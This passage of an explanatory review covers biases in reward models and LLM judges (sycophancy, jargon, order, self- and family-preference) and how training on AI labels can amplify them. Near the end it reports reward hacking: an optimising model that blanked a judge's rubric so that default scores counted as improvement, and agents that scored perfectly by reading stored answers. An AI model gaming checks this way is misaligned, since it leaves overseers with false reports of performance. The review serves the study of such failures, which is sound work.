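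The evidence of a bias specific to models is stronger for jargon and vagueness. Reward models chose responses with jargon or vague wording far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. LLM judges chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, but this average includes both bias and noise. For example, reward models chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of those pairs. Such disagreement is likely whenever two responses are nearly equal in quality.

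Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data for the source of the biases. When only one response had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, where little else differed, people chose the response with jargon less often. Perhaps jargon in the training data often came with real expertise, and the reward models learned to give higher scores for the jargon itself.

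Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify such a tendency. If a reward model attributes the whole 65.5% to the list itself, the settings that turned a 60–40 split into 98–2 would produce a policy that uses lists more than 99% of the time.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, kept the same winner, and added the new pairs to the training data. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did.

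This overcorrection follows from the method. In every added pair, the response with the feature loses, so the reward model never learns when a list is useful. A developer should first measure how often people prefer the feature when all else is equal, and correct only the excess. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the correction's effect on a chatbot is unknown.

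The instructions given to an LLM judge can also make it favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built rubrics around values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used them to train a small Llama model. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rubric emphasised the value than when the rubric suppressed it. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The effect is small, and developers can rewrite a rubric more easily than they can retrain human annotators.

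### Do accurate judges resist these cues?

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models for 12 biases, using pairs of responses that people had already compared. To test for a style bias, they added the stylistic feature to the worse response and removed it from the better one. To test for order bias, they moved the worse response to first place. The table shows how often these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

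| Judge | Accuracy before the change | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Agreement with user | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 66% | 41% | 35% | 40% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 84% | 31% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 11% | 22% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 83% | 16% | 20% | 6% | 14% | – |
| RewardBench 2 reward model (Llama 8B Instruct) | 83% | 38% | 35% | 21% | 20% | – |

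The last two rows show that accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to bias. The two reward models were equally accurate before the change, but the second flipped twice as often on average across all the biases tested (23% against 11%). A developer who compares them only on held-out labels would miss this difference.

The flip rates overstate the bias of the best judges because rewriting a pair can also correct a wrong verdict. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts changed from right to wrong but 291 changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by about 22.

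Zhou and colleagues also added sentences such as "I am a woman" to the better response. This flipped between 15% and 55% of the reward models' correct preferences, depending on the model and whether the sentence mentioned gender or race. The flips could reflect prejudice, or the reward models could be giving lower scores to any odd opening. Testing an equally irrelevant sentence, such as "I am a morning person", would help distinguish these explanations.

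### The order of the responses

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied order and family preference together, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared responses from all six pairs of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

In 55.4% of cases, the winner changed when the order changed. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Carelessness alone can't explain the highest rates. If a judge prefers one response and independently picks it with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability

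$$2p(1-p)$$

This is never more than 50%. A judge that ignored the content and chose whichever response came first with probability $q$ would reverse with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Gemma's rate fits a $q$ of about 0.88. Llama's and Qwen's rates could come from carelessness, a milder order bias or both.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties. This removes the effect of order but doubles the cost, and in this study it left no winner in more than half of the cases. Stronger judges give far fewer conflicting verdicts. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, moving the worse response to first place flipped only 8% to 10% of correct verdicts from DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 55.4% figure applies to four families of open models from 2024, not to LLM judges in general.

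### Do judges favour their own responses?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models rated their own text higher than other text that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text.

A strong model should prefer its own responses when they are better, so self-preference is not necessarily bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' self-preference was justified on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own. But it also chose its own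 answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was the wrong one.

A judge that always voted for itself could produce both of these figures. Suppose the judge wrote one answer in each of 100 pairs, exactly one answer per pair is correct, and the judge's answer is correct in 95. If it always chooses its own answer, it is right 95% of the time, but it also chooses that answer in all five pairs where it is wrong. The 96.6% therefore mostly measures how good Qwen is at mathematics. Chen and colleagues also report that better problem-solvers are better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. That finding has the same weakness, because every comparison included the judge's own answer.

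The 86% doesn't prove favouritism either. A model that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning against right ones, and other models' wrong answers a 34% chance. Only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference, and it comes from just 20 questions.

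Across 37,448 comparisons, including open-ended tasks, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some self-preference remained, particularly on factual questions and in larger models. The control helps developers choose a fix. If a judge can't tell which answer is right, the developer needs a better judge or a program that checks the answer, but if it favours its own answers, another model of similar ability would do.

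Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found mixed results, with more self-preference in some Qwen models. Reasoning may still make a judge more accurate, but it doesn't reliably reduce self-preference.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two other models score the responses and used only pairs with nearly equal scores. They compared how often each of 20 judges chose its own response with how often it chose a given response when neither was its own. The difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight judges favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models, and three did neither.

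The pairs may have been less equal than this suggests, because the researchers treated scores within 0.25 points as equal, but their two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average. A judge that prefers long, friendly answers probably also writes them, so it could favour its own responses without identifying them as its own. Having judges pick separate winners for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority, reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

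In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's sets. The researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

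When the sets were labelled, however, the ten judges gave those described as "your own selection" an average of about 0.4 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those described as another model's, regardless of who had chosen them. Developers can avoid this by not telling judges who wrote what. The result without labels is less reassuring for ordinary text, because the design removed the stylistic clues that might let a judge recognise its own work.

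### Do judges favour their own family?

A developer who stops a model from judging its own responses may still use a judge from the same family. Awuni and colleagues measured how much sharing a family matters. In each comparison, a response got 1 point if it won in both presentation orders, 0 if it lost in both, and half a point if the verdicts conflicted. Its support is its average score, shown here as a percentage.

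| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Naive lift | Support from other families' judges | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 5.7 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

The naive lift compares how a judge treats its own family's responses with how it treats those of other families. It mostly follows differences in response quality, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen looks very biased by this measure and Yi looks fair, but all the judges together rated Qwen's responses the best in the panel and Yi's the worst.

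The corrected lift asks instead whether Qwen's responses get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. The responses are the same on both sides, so their quality cancels out. In symbols, the support that judge $j$ gives to family $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how good family $c$'s responses are, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support they get from judge $j$. Both average zero across the families. For family $f$, the naive lift is $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$. The corrected lift removes the quality term $b_f$, leaving $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

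All four corrected lifts are positive and average 6.7 percentage points. Each judge is compared with the other three, but that group isn't neutral because it includes each rival's own judge. Compared with the average of all four judges, the lift is about 5 points. Conflicting verdicts pull the result towards zero. The lift was 21 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but this isn't a better estimate because that group contains easier pairs and more of Qwen's verdicts.

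The effect barely changed when adjusted for length and style, or for human verdicts on a subset of 248 pairs. The lift was still 6.6 points when smaller judges were run at higher numerical precision. Without the Qwen judge, however, it fell to 3.7 points.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for their own family's text. Each judge predicted that text more easily, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since the same training could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Testing the cause would require changing how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

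A 6.7-point lift is too small to affect a clear choice between good and bad advice, but it could affect the choice between two strong models. It could also bias a preference dataset towards one model family's style if the same judge labels every pair. The effect may differ in current closed models, which the study did not include.

### What can a mixed panel cancel?

Combining annotators helps when their biases point in different directions, and family preference is the best case. When a Qwen response is compared with a Llama response, a Qwen judge and a Llama judge each tend to favor their own family's response, so a panel with one of each removes much of the bias. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes probably came from other differences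 between the judges, such as how strongly the order of the responses affected them.

Combining people with models can cancel other biases, but not those they share.

| Feature | People | Models | Would combining them help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Usually prefer them | Usually prefer them | No |
| Jargon and vagueness | Less attracted than models | Reward models often prefer them | Yes, through the human labels |
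| Confident tone | Miss more factual errors | Weak judges flip often, stronger ones less | Yes, if the judge knows the facts |
| Agreement with the user | No overall preference in matched pairs, but a preference among Chatbot Arena voters | LLM judges often prefer it | Only with annotators who don't share the user's belief |

Adding more models has limited value because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli gave nine LLM judges the same 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For $k$ judges with correlation $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

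$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For the nine judges, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges, and for a hundred judges with the same correlation it would give only 2.5. The judges assigned labels such as "contradiction" rather than choosing between two chatbot answers, so the correlation may be different for preference data. But the formula still shows why a tenth similar judge adds little. An annotator who looks up the facts, or a program that runs the code, is more likely to catch an error that the whole panel shares.

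## When does training on AI labels amplify a bias?

The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, a lift of 6.7 percentage points, would make little difference to one batch of labels. Whether such a bias grows depends on what developers do next, and three quite different arrangements all count as training on AI feedback:

- A strong model labels a dataset once, and developers train other models on it. GPT-4 did this for UltraFeedback.
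- A model writes responses, judges them itself, learns from its own verdicts, and repeats the process for several rounds.
- Models that learned from earlier models' outputs become the annotators for the next generation, possibly at a different company.

One-off labelling can pass on a bias and even exaggerate it, but it doesn't change the labeller's own bias. GPT-4, for example, labelled UltraFeedback but learned nothing from the models trained on it. A feedback loop requires repeated rounds of labelling and training. Developers create one deliberately when they have a model label its own responses, and each round may take days. A loop can also form without planning across generations of models, with each round taking months or years.

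### How a 55–45 preference adds up

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's responses open by praising the user's question. The praise adds nothing to their quality, but when an LLM judge compares a response that has it with one that doesn't, it picks the one with praise 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Under the usual penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of praise by

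$$e^{0.20/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, this factor is 1.22, so the odds of praise rise from 0.25 to 0.31 and the share of responses with praise rises from 20% to 23%.

The result of the second round depends on which model the developer uses as the reference. If the developer keeps the original one and the judge's preference doesn't change, the best policy doesn't change either, so the share stays at 23% in every later round. If the newly trained model becomes the reference, the odds grow by another factor of 1.22 each round. The last column of the table shows what happens when the judge's score gap also widens by 20% per round.

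| Rounds | Original reference kept | Reference replaced each round | Reference replaced, judge's bias growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 23% | 31% | 34% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 53% |
| 10 | 23% | 65% | 98% |

By the tenth round, the judge in the last column prefers praise 74% of the time. Keeping the original reference would hold the share to 41% even with that judge.

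The original reference offers much less protection when $\beta$ is small, because a weak penalty can turn a small bias into a large one without repeated rounds. One round at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds by exactly as much as ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ with a new reference each time, so a developer who uses the weaker penalty reaches 65% in a single round.

The example assumes that training reaches the best policy every time, that praise is unrelated to anything else the judge favors, and that the judge's preference for praise doesn't weaken as praise becomes more common. The last assumption is fairly realistic, because a judge that compares only two responses at a time can't detect that all of them begin with a compliment, as a user who read fifty would.

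### What one round can do

Liu and colleagues' experiments with survey opinions show that models can exaggerate an imbalance without any loop. The experiments compared five training sequences: supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance in direct answers, but the two that ended with GRPO exaggerated it least.

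Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO provides little training signal once most of the sampled answers agree, whereas DPO keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. When they used the trained models as teachers for smaller ones, the students picked up the teachers' opinions even from training data with no explicit opinion questions. Removing every political question from a teacher's output may therefore not prevent a student from picking up the teacher's political opinions.

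Training can amplify a trait even if the judge doesn't favour it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed that RLHF can amplify an unwanted bias that tends to accompany a model's better responses.

One-off labelling also makes the results harder to measure. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "preference leakage" for a judge's bias towards student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The judge and the data generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. In each case, the student has learned to write somewhat like the judge, and the judge may reward the resemblance. A developer who trains on data from one company's model and evaluates with another model from the same company can mistake this bias for progress. If the judge then labels the student's responses for another round of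 training, it may reward the resemblance again.

### When a model judges its own responses

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many ways models can supply their own training signal. Yuan, Pang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, reported the best-known experiment in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. The model then wrote four responses to each of several thousand new prompts and scored each response out of 5 three times. For each prompt, the responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. They trained the model on 3,964 of these pairs by DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, then used the new model to produce 6,942 pairs for a second round.

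| | Before self-labelling | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of a response | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The lengths, probably measured in characters, grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, which looks like the compounding in the example. The model also became a slightly better judge, at least as measured by its agreement with people. A more accurate judge can still favour long answers, and so can the people it agrees with.

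The experiment can't show how much of the extra length was bias. GPT-4 chose the winners on AlpacaEval, with no adjustment for length, and longer answers may have been better. The researchers also made three blind judgments on each of 50 prompts, and overall these favored the same side as GPT-4's. The second round used more pairs than the first, so its larger effect may not come from a growing bias. Yuan and colleagues call the results preliminary and list the growth in length and the lack of safety tests among the limitations.

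A fixed judge can produce the same pattern. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (NeurIPS 2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B by repeated DPO on its own responses to prompts from Anthropic HH, which a separate LLM ranked for helpfulness. The model's responses became much longer than they were at the start, and longer than those of a model trained by ordinary RLHF. The annotator didn't learn anything between rounds, so this lengthening didn't require its bias to increase.

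Ren and colleagues then told the annotator that it was laconic and preferred concise answers. Response length grew more slowly, and the policy stayed about as helpful. A stronger version of the instruction shortened the responses further but made them much less helpful. Such instructions are an easy way to reduce a bias that the developer already knows about.

Self-judging can also make a trait rarer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from 2026, studies a simple version in which a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also makes the current model the reference in every round. Putting that reward into the penalised objective gives

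$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If there are only two possible responses and $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the odds between them. A response that the model gives 60% of the time rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. One that it gives 20% of the time falls to 6% and then to 0.4%. The model ends up almost always giving the response it already gave most often. This helps if that response is right, as it often is for a capable model, but hurts if there were several good responses.

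Real LLM judges follow written criteria and don't simply reward probable text. But in Awuni and colleagues' study, text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and this predictability accounted for much of the judges' preference for their own family's text. Some of this sharpening therefore probably occurs in practice.

### Starting over or carrying on

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of repeated preference training in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating something changes nothing. They used DPO to give a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, gushing tone, and then ran further rounds. In every pair, the preferred response came from the previous round's model and the rejected one came from the original model. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the trait appeared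 in answers to 12 questions.

When each round continued from the previous round's weights, both traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. The text mostly stayed coherent, although the sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. Roe and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit how many rounds of DPO they stack.

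No judge took part in this experiment. The newest model won every comparison by design, a far stronger preference than 55–45, so the result says little about how fast an actual judge's bias would grow. What it isolates is the effect of carrying the weights forward, and the mathematics of DPO helps explain that effect. If $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ writes the winners and $\pi_0$ the losers, the policy that minimises the loss is

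$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{start}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model from which the round starts, which Roe and colleagues also used as the reference. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the first training raised a trait from 20% to 23%. If every round restarts from the original model, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ equals $\pi_0$ and the two cancel, so the new model is the same as the previous one and the trait stays at 23%. If every round continues from the previous model, the change in log odds since the original model doubles each time, and the trait rises to 27%, 36%, 55% and 86% over four rounds.

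The formula also gives a reason not to rely on restarts alone, since at $\beta = 0.5$ the change doubles every round even with a restart, and smaller values make it grow faster. Developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1, as did Roe and colleagues in at least one run. Their restarts probably worked because each round was short and stopped far from the minimum of the loss. The one exception they found fits this explanation. With a large dataset and a learning rate that never declined, the trait grew despite the restarts, though only until the second round.

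### Does copying without labels amplify a trait?

In much of the research cited on feedback loops, researchers train each model on text generated by the previous one, without using preferences. This research is relevant to the slow loop between generations, because chatbots' text ends up on the web and in later training data. Preference training works differently, because a label pushes the model towards one response and away from another. Imitation only copies, so if 20% of the responses contain praise, a perfect copy will produce praise 20% of the time.

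Roe and colleagues tested this as well, restarting from the original model each round and training it to imitate the previous round's model. Traits mostly stayed level or faded. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 new responses per round, but almost vanished by the sixth round with 26 initial examples. When they repeated the run in which it grew ten times with different random seeds, it never grew again. Sycophancy, which had grown in another run, grew again in five of ten repeats. When they used free-form documents instead of chat responses, the trait grew by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale in 12 of 270 runs.

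Small samples explain some of this instability. If the true share is 20%, the share in 30 sampled responses has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a round can easily begin with 13% or 27%. With 1,000 responses the standard error is 1.3 points, and in the larger runs the traits stayed nearly constant, in one case for 20 rounds. Where traits grew, the text often degraded, and one model that had reached the top of the scale for luckiness was writing little except emojis.

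Other researchers have found steadier growth from copying:

- Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Roe and colleagues cite, trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own political articles and found that its political bias grew.
- *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports on models that identify people's occupations from short biographies. The gap between men and women in how often the model was right generally widened over rounds of training on generated text. It stayed between roughly 11 and 13 points over rounds of training on human text, so repeated training alone was not the cause. The gap also widened before general ability fell much, so a developer watching only ordinary benchmarks would have missed it.
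- *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that passing 50,000 passages to each new generation slowed the growth of biases but didn't stop it.

In a related 2024 study, Wenda Xu and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own text over several rounds, rather than training them on preference pairs. The writing became more fluent, but the models' bias in favour of their own output grew.

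The origin of the traits may explain the conflict with Roe and colleagues. They planted unusual traits such as superstition, towards which a fresh copy of Qwen has no particular inclination. Gender stereotypes and political leanings come from pretraining, so a new model has them before it is trained on any generated text. Copying errors would then tend to weaken a planted trait and strengthen an inherited one. No published comparison has tested this by running both kinds of trait through the same loop.

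### Iterated learning

The psychological theory of iterated learning predicts this difference. In iterated learning, each person in a chain learns from the previous person's behaviour and produces the examples for the next. Experimenters have used such chains to study how languages and categories change. Over many generations, the behaviour drifts towards whatever the learners were inclined to believe at the start.

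Suppose each learner begins 60% confident that good answers are long and 40% confident that they are short. It sees one example that slightly favours short answers, because someone who believed in short answers would produce it 55% of the time and someone who believed in long ones 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in short answers rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.55}{0.4 \times 0.55 + 0.6 \times 0.45} \approx 45\%$$

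A learner that acts on its most likely belief still writes only long answers, and so will every learner after it. If it instead acted on each belief in proportion to its confidence, it would write short answers 45% of the time, and a chain of such learners would settle at the original 60–40 split. The bias therefore grows partly because each learner always acts on its most likely belief.

Ren and colleagues studied chains of learners in which each generation learns from the previous one's output. They proved that if the learners choose their most likely belief, a long enough chain settles on a belief that their initial inclinations favour. Filtering the examples between generations changes the outcome by excluding some beliefs. They argue that language models behave approximately like this. They tested the idea mostly by putting one generation's output into the next one's prompt, without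 any training.

In one test, a model invented 20 acronyms per generation after seeing the previous 20. Models tend to prefer common words. When a chain began with 4 common words among the 20 acronyms, their share rose to 94%. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share ended at 25%, with large variation between runs. The results matched the prediction about bias, but showing a model 20 examples in a prompt is very different from training it, and only the DPO experiment on length used preference training.

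### When does a loop settle down?

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studied systems, including image classifiers and text generators, in which a model's outputs become part of its later training data. It similarly found that bias grew less when the outputs resembled random samples from the training data than when the model always gave its most likely output.

Developers often make a language model's output less random by lowering a setting called the temperature. Setting it to 0.7 raises the odds of a choice that depends on a single token to the power 1/0.7. A 60% option becomes 64%, and a 20% option becomes 12%. If the next model copies those outputs perfectly and also runs at 0.7, the original 60% option becomes 70%. The distortion in this example comes entirely from how the developer samples the text.

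Training only on selected outputs changes the result again. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed a model trained repeatedly on the outputs of its own that people prefer. According to Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, they showed that such a model can end up producing only outputs that maximise the average reward. This is desirable if the reward is sound, but the argument doesn't require the selection to be human or wise, so a model trained on a biased judge's selections could likewise end up producing only what that judge scores highest.

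Human data in each round limits how far this goes. Suppose the model writes two responses to each prompt, the judge with the 55–45 preference picks one, and the next model imitates the winners. Developers mix in some human-written responses, of which 20% contain praise. If $p$ is the current share with praise and $h$ is the fraction of human data, the next share is

$$0.2h + (1-h)\left[p + 0.1\,p(1-p)\right]$$

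Setting this equal to $p$ gives the share at which the loop stops changing.

| Human data in each round | Eventual share of responses with praise |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 22% |

Even when only a tenth of the responses are human, they make a large difference, because they pull the model back toward the human level of praise every round, while the judge's bias raises it only slightly. A stronger bias would take more human data to limit. If the human responses also had too much praise, the model would settle at a level above theirs.

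Zhang and colleagues proved that two models training on each other's outputs also settle at a single stable point if the fraction of real data in each round is high enough. The proof assumes a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't have, although the researchers report that their experiments behaved as predicted even when this assumption didn't hold. The required fraction depends on properties of the models that would be hard to measure for a chatbot, so the theorem supports keeping human data, but developers would struggle to use it to calculate how much.

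They also find, more surprisingly, that more human selection can make a model serve its own users worse. Company A's users pick the outputs they like, and these enter the training data of company B's model. B's outputs then return to A's training data, altered by B's training and by the tastes of B's users. This loop can weaken or even reverse the effect of A's selection, whereas in the single-model theory more selection always helps. A settled loop is therefore predictable, but its outcome may be one that neither company's users would have chosen.

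### Human labels that come from a chatbot

A developer who pays people for labels may be buying AI labels without knowing it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's MTurk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Picking one of two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less to gain from using a chatbot, but their choices also leave no text that could reveal that they used one.

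Suppose 40% of the workers paste both responses into a chatbot that picks the one with praise 60% of the time, and the other workers have no preference about praise. The combined labels then favour praise 54% to 46%, nearly the same as the AI judge in the example. Over ten rounds with a new reference each time and $\beta$ at 1, the share of responses with praise would rise from 20% to 55%, while the developer believes that all the labels are human.

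The usual quality checks could make this worse. Workers who consult the same chatbot will agree with one another more than workers who think for themselves, and each will be more consistent when asked the same question twice. A developer who keeps the most consistent workers might keep the chatbot users and drop the others. Anthropic HH predates ChatGPT, so its labels are unlikely to have this problem. Newer datasets could have it, and where a dataset has several labels per comparison, more than one could come from the same model.

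Remedies for a feedback loop depend on knowing which data came from humans, so uncertainty about the source weakens all of them a little. Supervising annotators or recording their working sessions would help, but it also makes each label more expensive.

### Which remedies work?

Adding human data is the best-supported way to limit the amplification of bias, though most of the evidence comes from experiments on generated text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* found no steady growth in bias when models were trained on human text. *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?*, which reproduces part of Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2, reports that two methods, Preservation and Accumulation, both reduced the growth of political bias. As their names suggest, they keep earlier data instead of replacing all of it with new output. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), fine-tuning on human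 data reduced Llama models' preference for their own output more than fine-tuning on generated data did, but the larger model still strongly preferred machine-written text in general. None of these experiments tests how many human preference labels a developer has to add to each round of DPO.

A second judge slows the loop if it doesn't share the first one's bias. Combining the 55–45 judge with one that is indifferent to praise lowers the overall preference to 52.5%. After ten rounds with a new reference each time, the share would be 40% instead of 65%. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* found that training on data from several models reduced self-preference only slightly more than training on data from one.

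Checkable rewards take the decision away from the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes failures without such checks in systems where one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to improve a score. One system was meant to make a judge's ratings of code match reference ratings on a five-point scale. The optimising model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's output contained no ratings and the software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system accepted the change as an improvement. In another case, agents achieved a perfect score by reading stored answers, when their true success rate was 68%.

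Wahi's solution was to let mechanical checks overrule the LLM judge, but never let the judge overrule the checks. The observations come from one set of commercial systems, and the loops changed prompts, not model weights. They still show how an error that would be harmless in a single evaluation can cause problems under repeated optimisation. The checks also need care, because in both cases the flaw was in the software around the judge. There is no such check for tone, such as whether an explanation should begin with a compliment.

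When no program can judge whether a trait is good or bad, a developer can still count how often it appears. If every round's model is run on the same prompts, about 1,200 responses from each would reveal a rise from 20% to 23%, since the difference would be twice its standard error. A simple rule or a person has to do the counting, because an LLM judge that is biased toward the trait may not count it impartially. This works only for traits that somebody thought to look for, a problem that Ren and colleagues also raise and have not yet solved.

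### Does WildFeedback measure the loop?

Shi and colleagues cite the feedback loop as a reason to learn from users instead of from GPT-4's labels, but they don't test for one. They trained each model with one pass of supervised fine-tuning and one of DPO, then compared the results on benchmarks. They didn't use any trained model to label data for a later one, or track any trait from round to round. The models trained on WildFeedback mostly scored higher than those trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, but that could happen whether or not the GPT-4 labels had started a loop.

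WildFeedback also relies on an LLM. GPT-4 decides which messages express satisfaction or dissatisfaction and summarises what the user wanted. It writes the preferred responses in one version of the dataset and discards pairs that don't fit its summary in the other. The users' complaints add information from outside the model, which a purely self-labelling loop lacks. But GPT-4's biases can still enter the data when it interprets a complaint or writes a preferred response, and if the trained model later did this work instead, the self-labelling loop would return.

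## Does learning from users' own reactions avoid these faults?

In-situ feedback is what users do or say about a response while using a system for their own purposes. For example, if a chatbot recommends a hot wash for a wool jumper and the user replies "Won't that shrink it?", the reply shows which part of the answer was wrong. It comes from someone who needed the answer, and the developer paid nothing for it. Some chatbots collect in-situ feedback with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but most published methods extract it from users' follow-up messages.

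### How WildFeedback turns a complaint into a preference pair

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o label every user message in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations, using nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. It detected satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. Together these make up at most 12.8% of the total, since some conversations may contain both.

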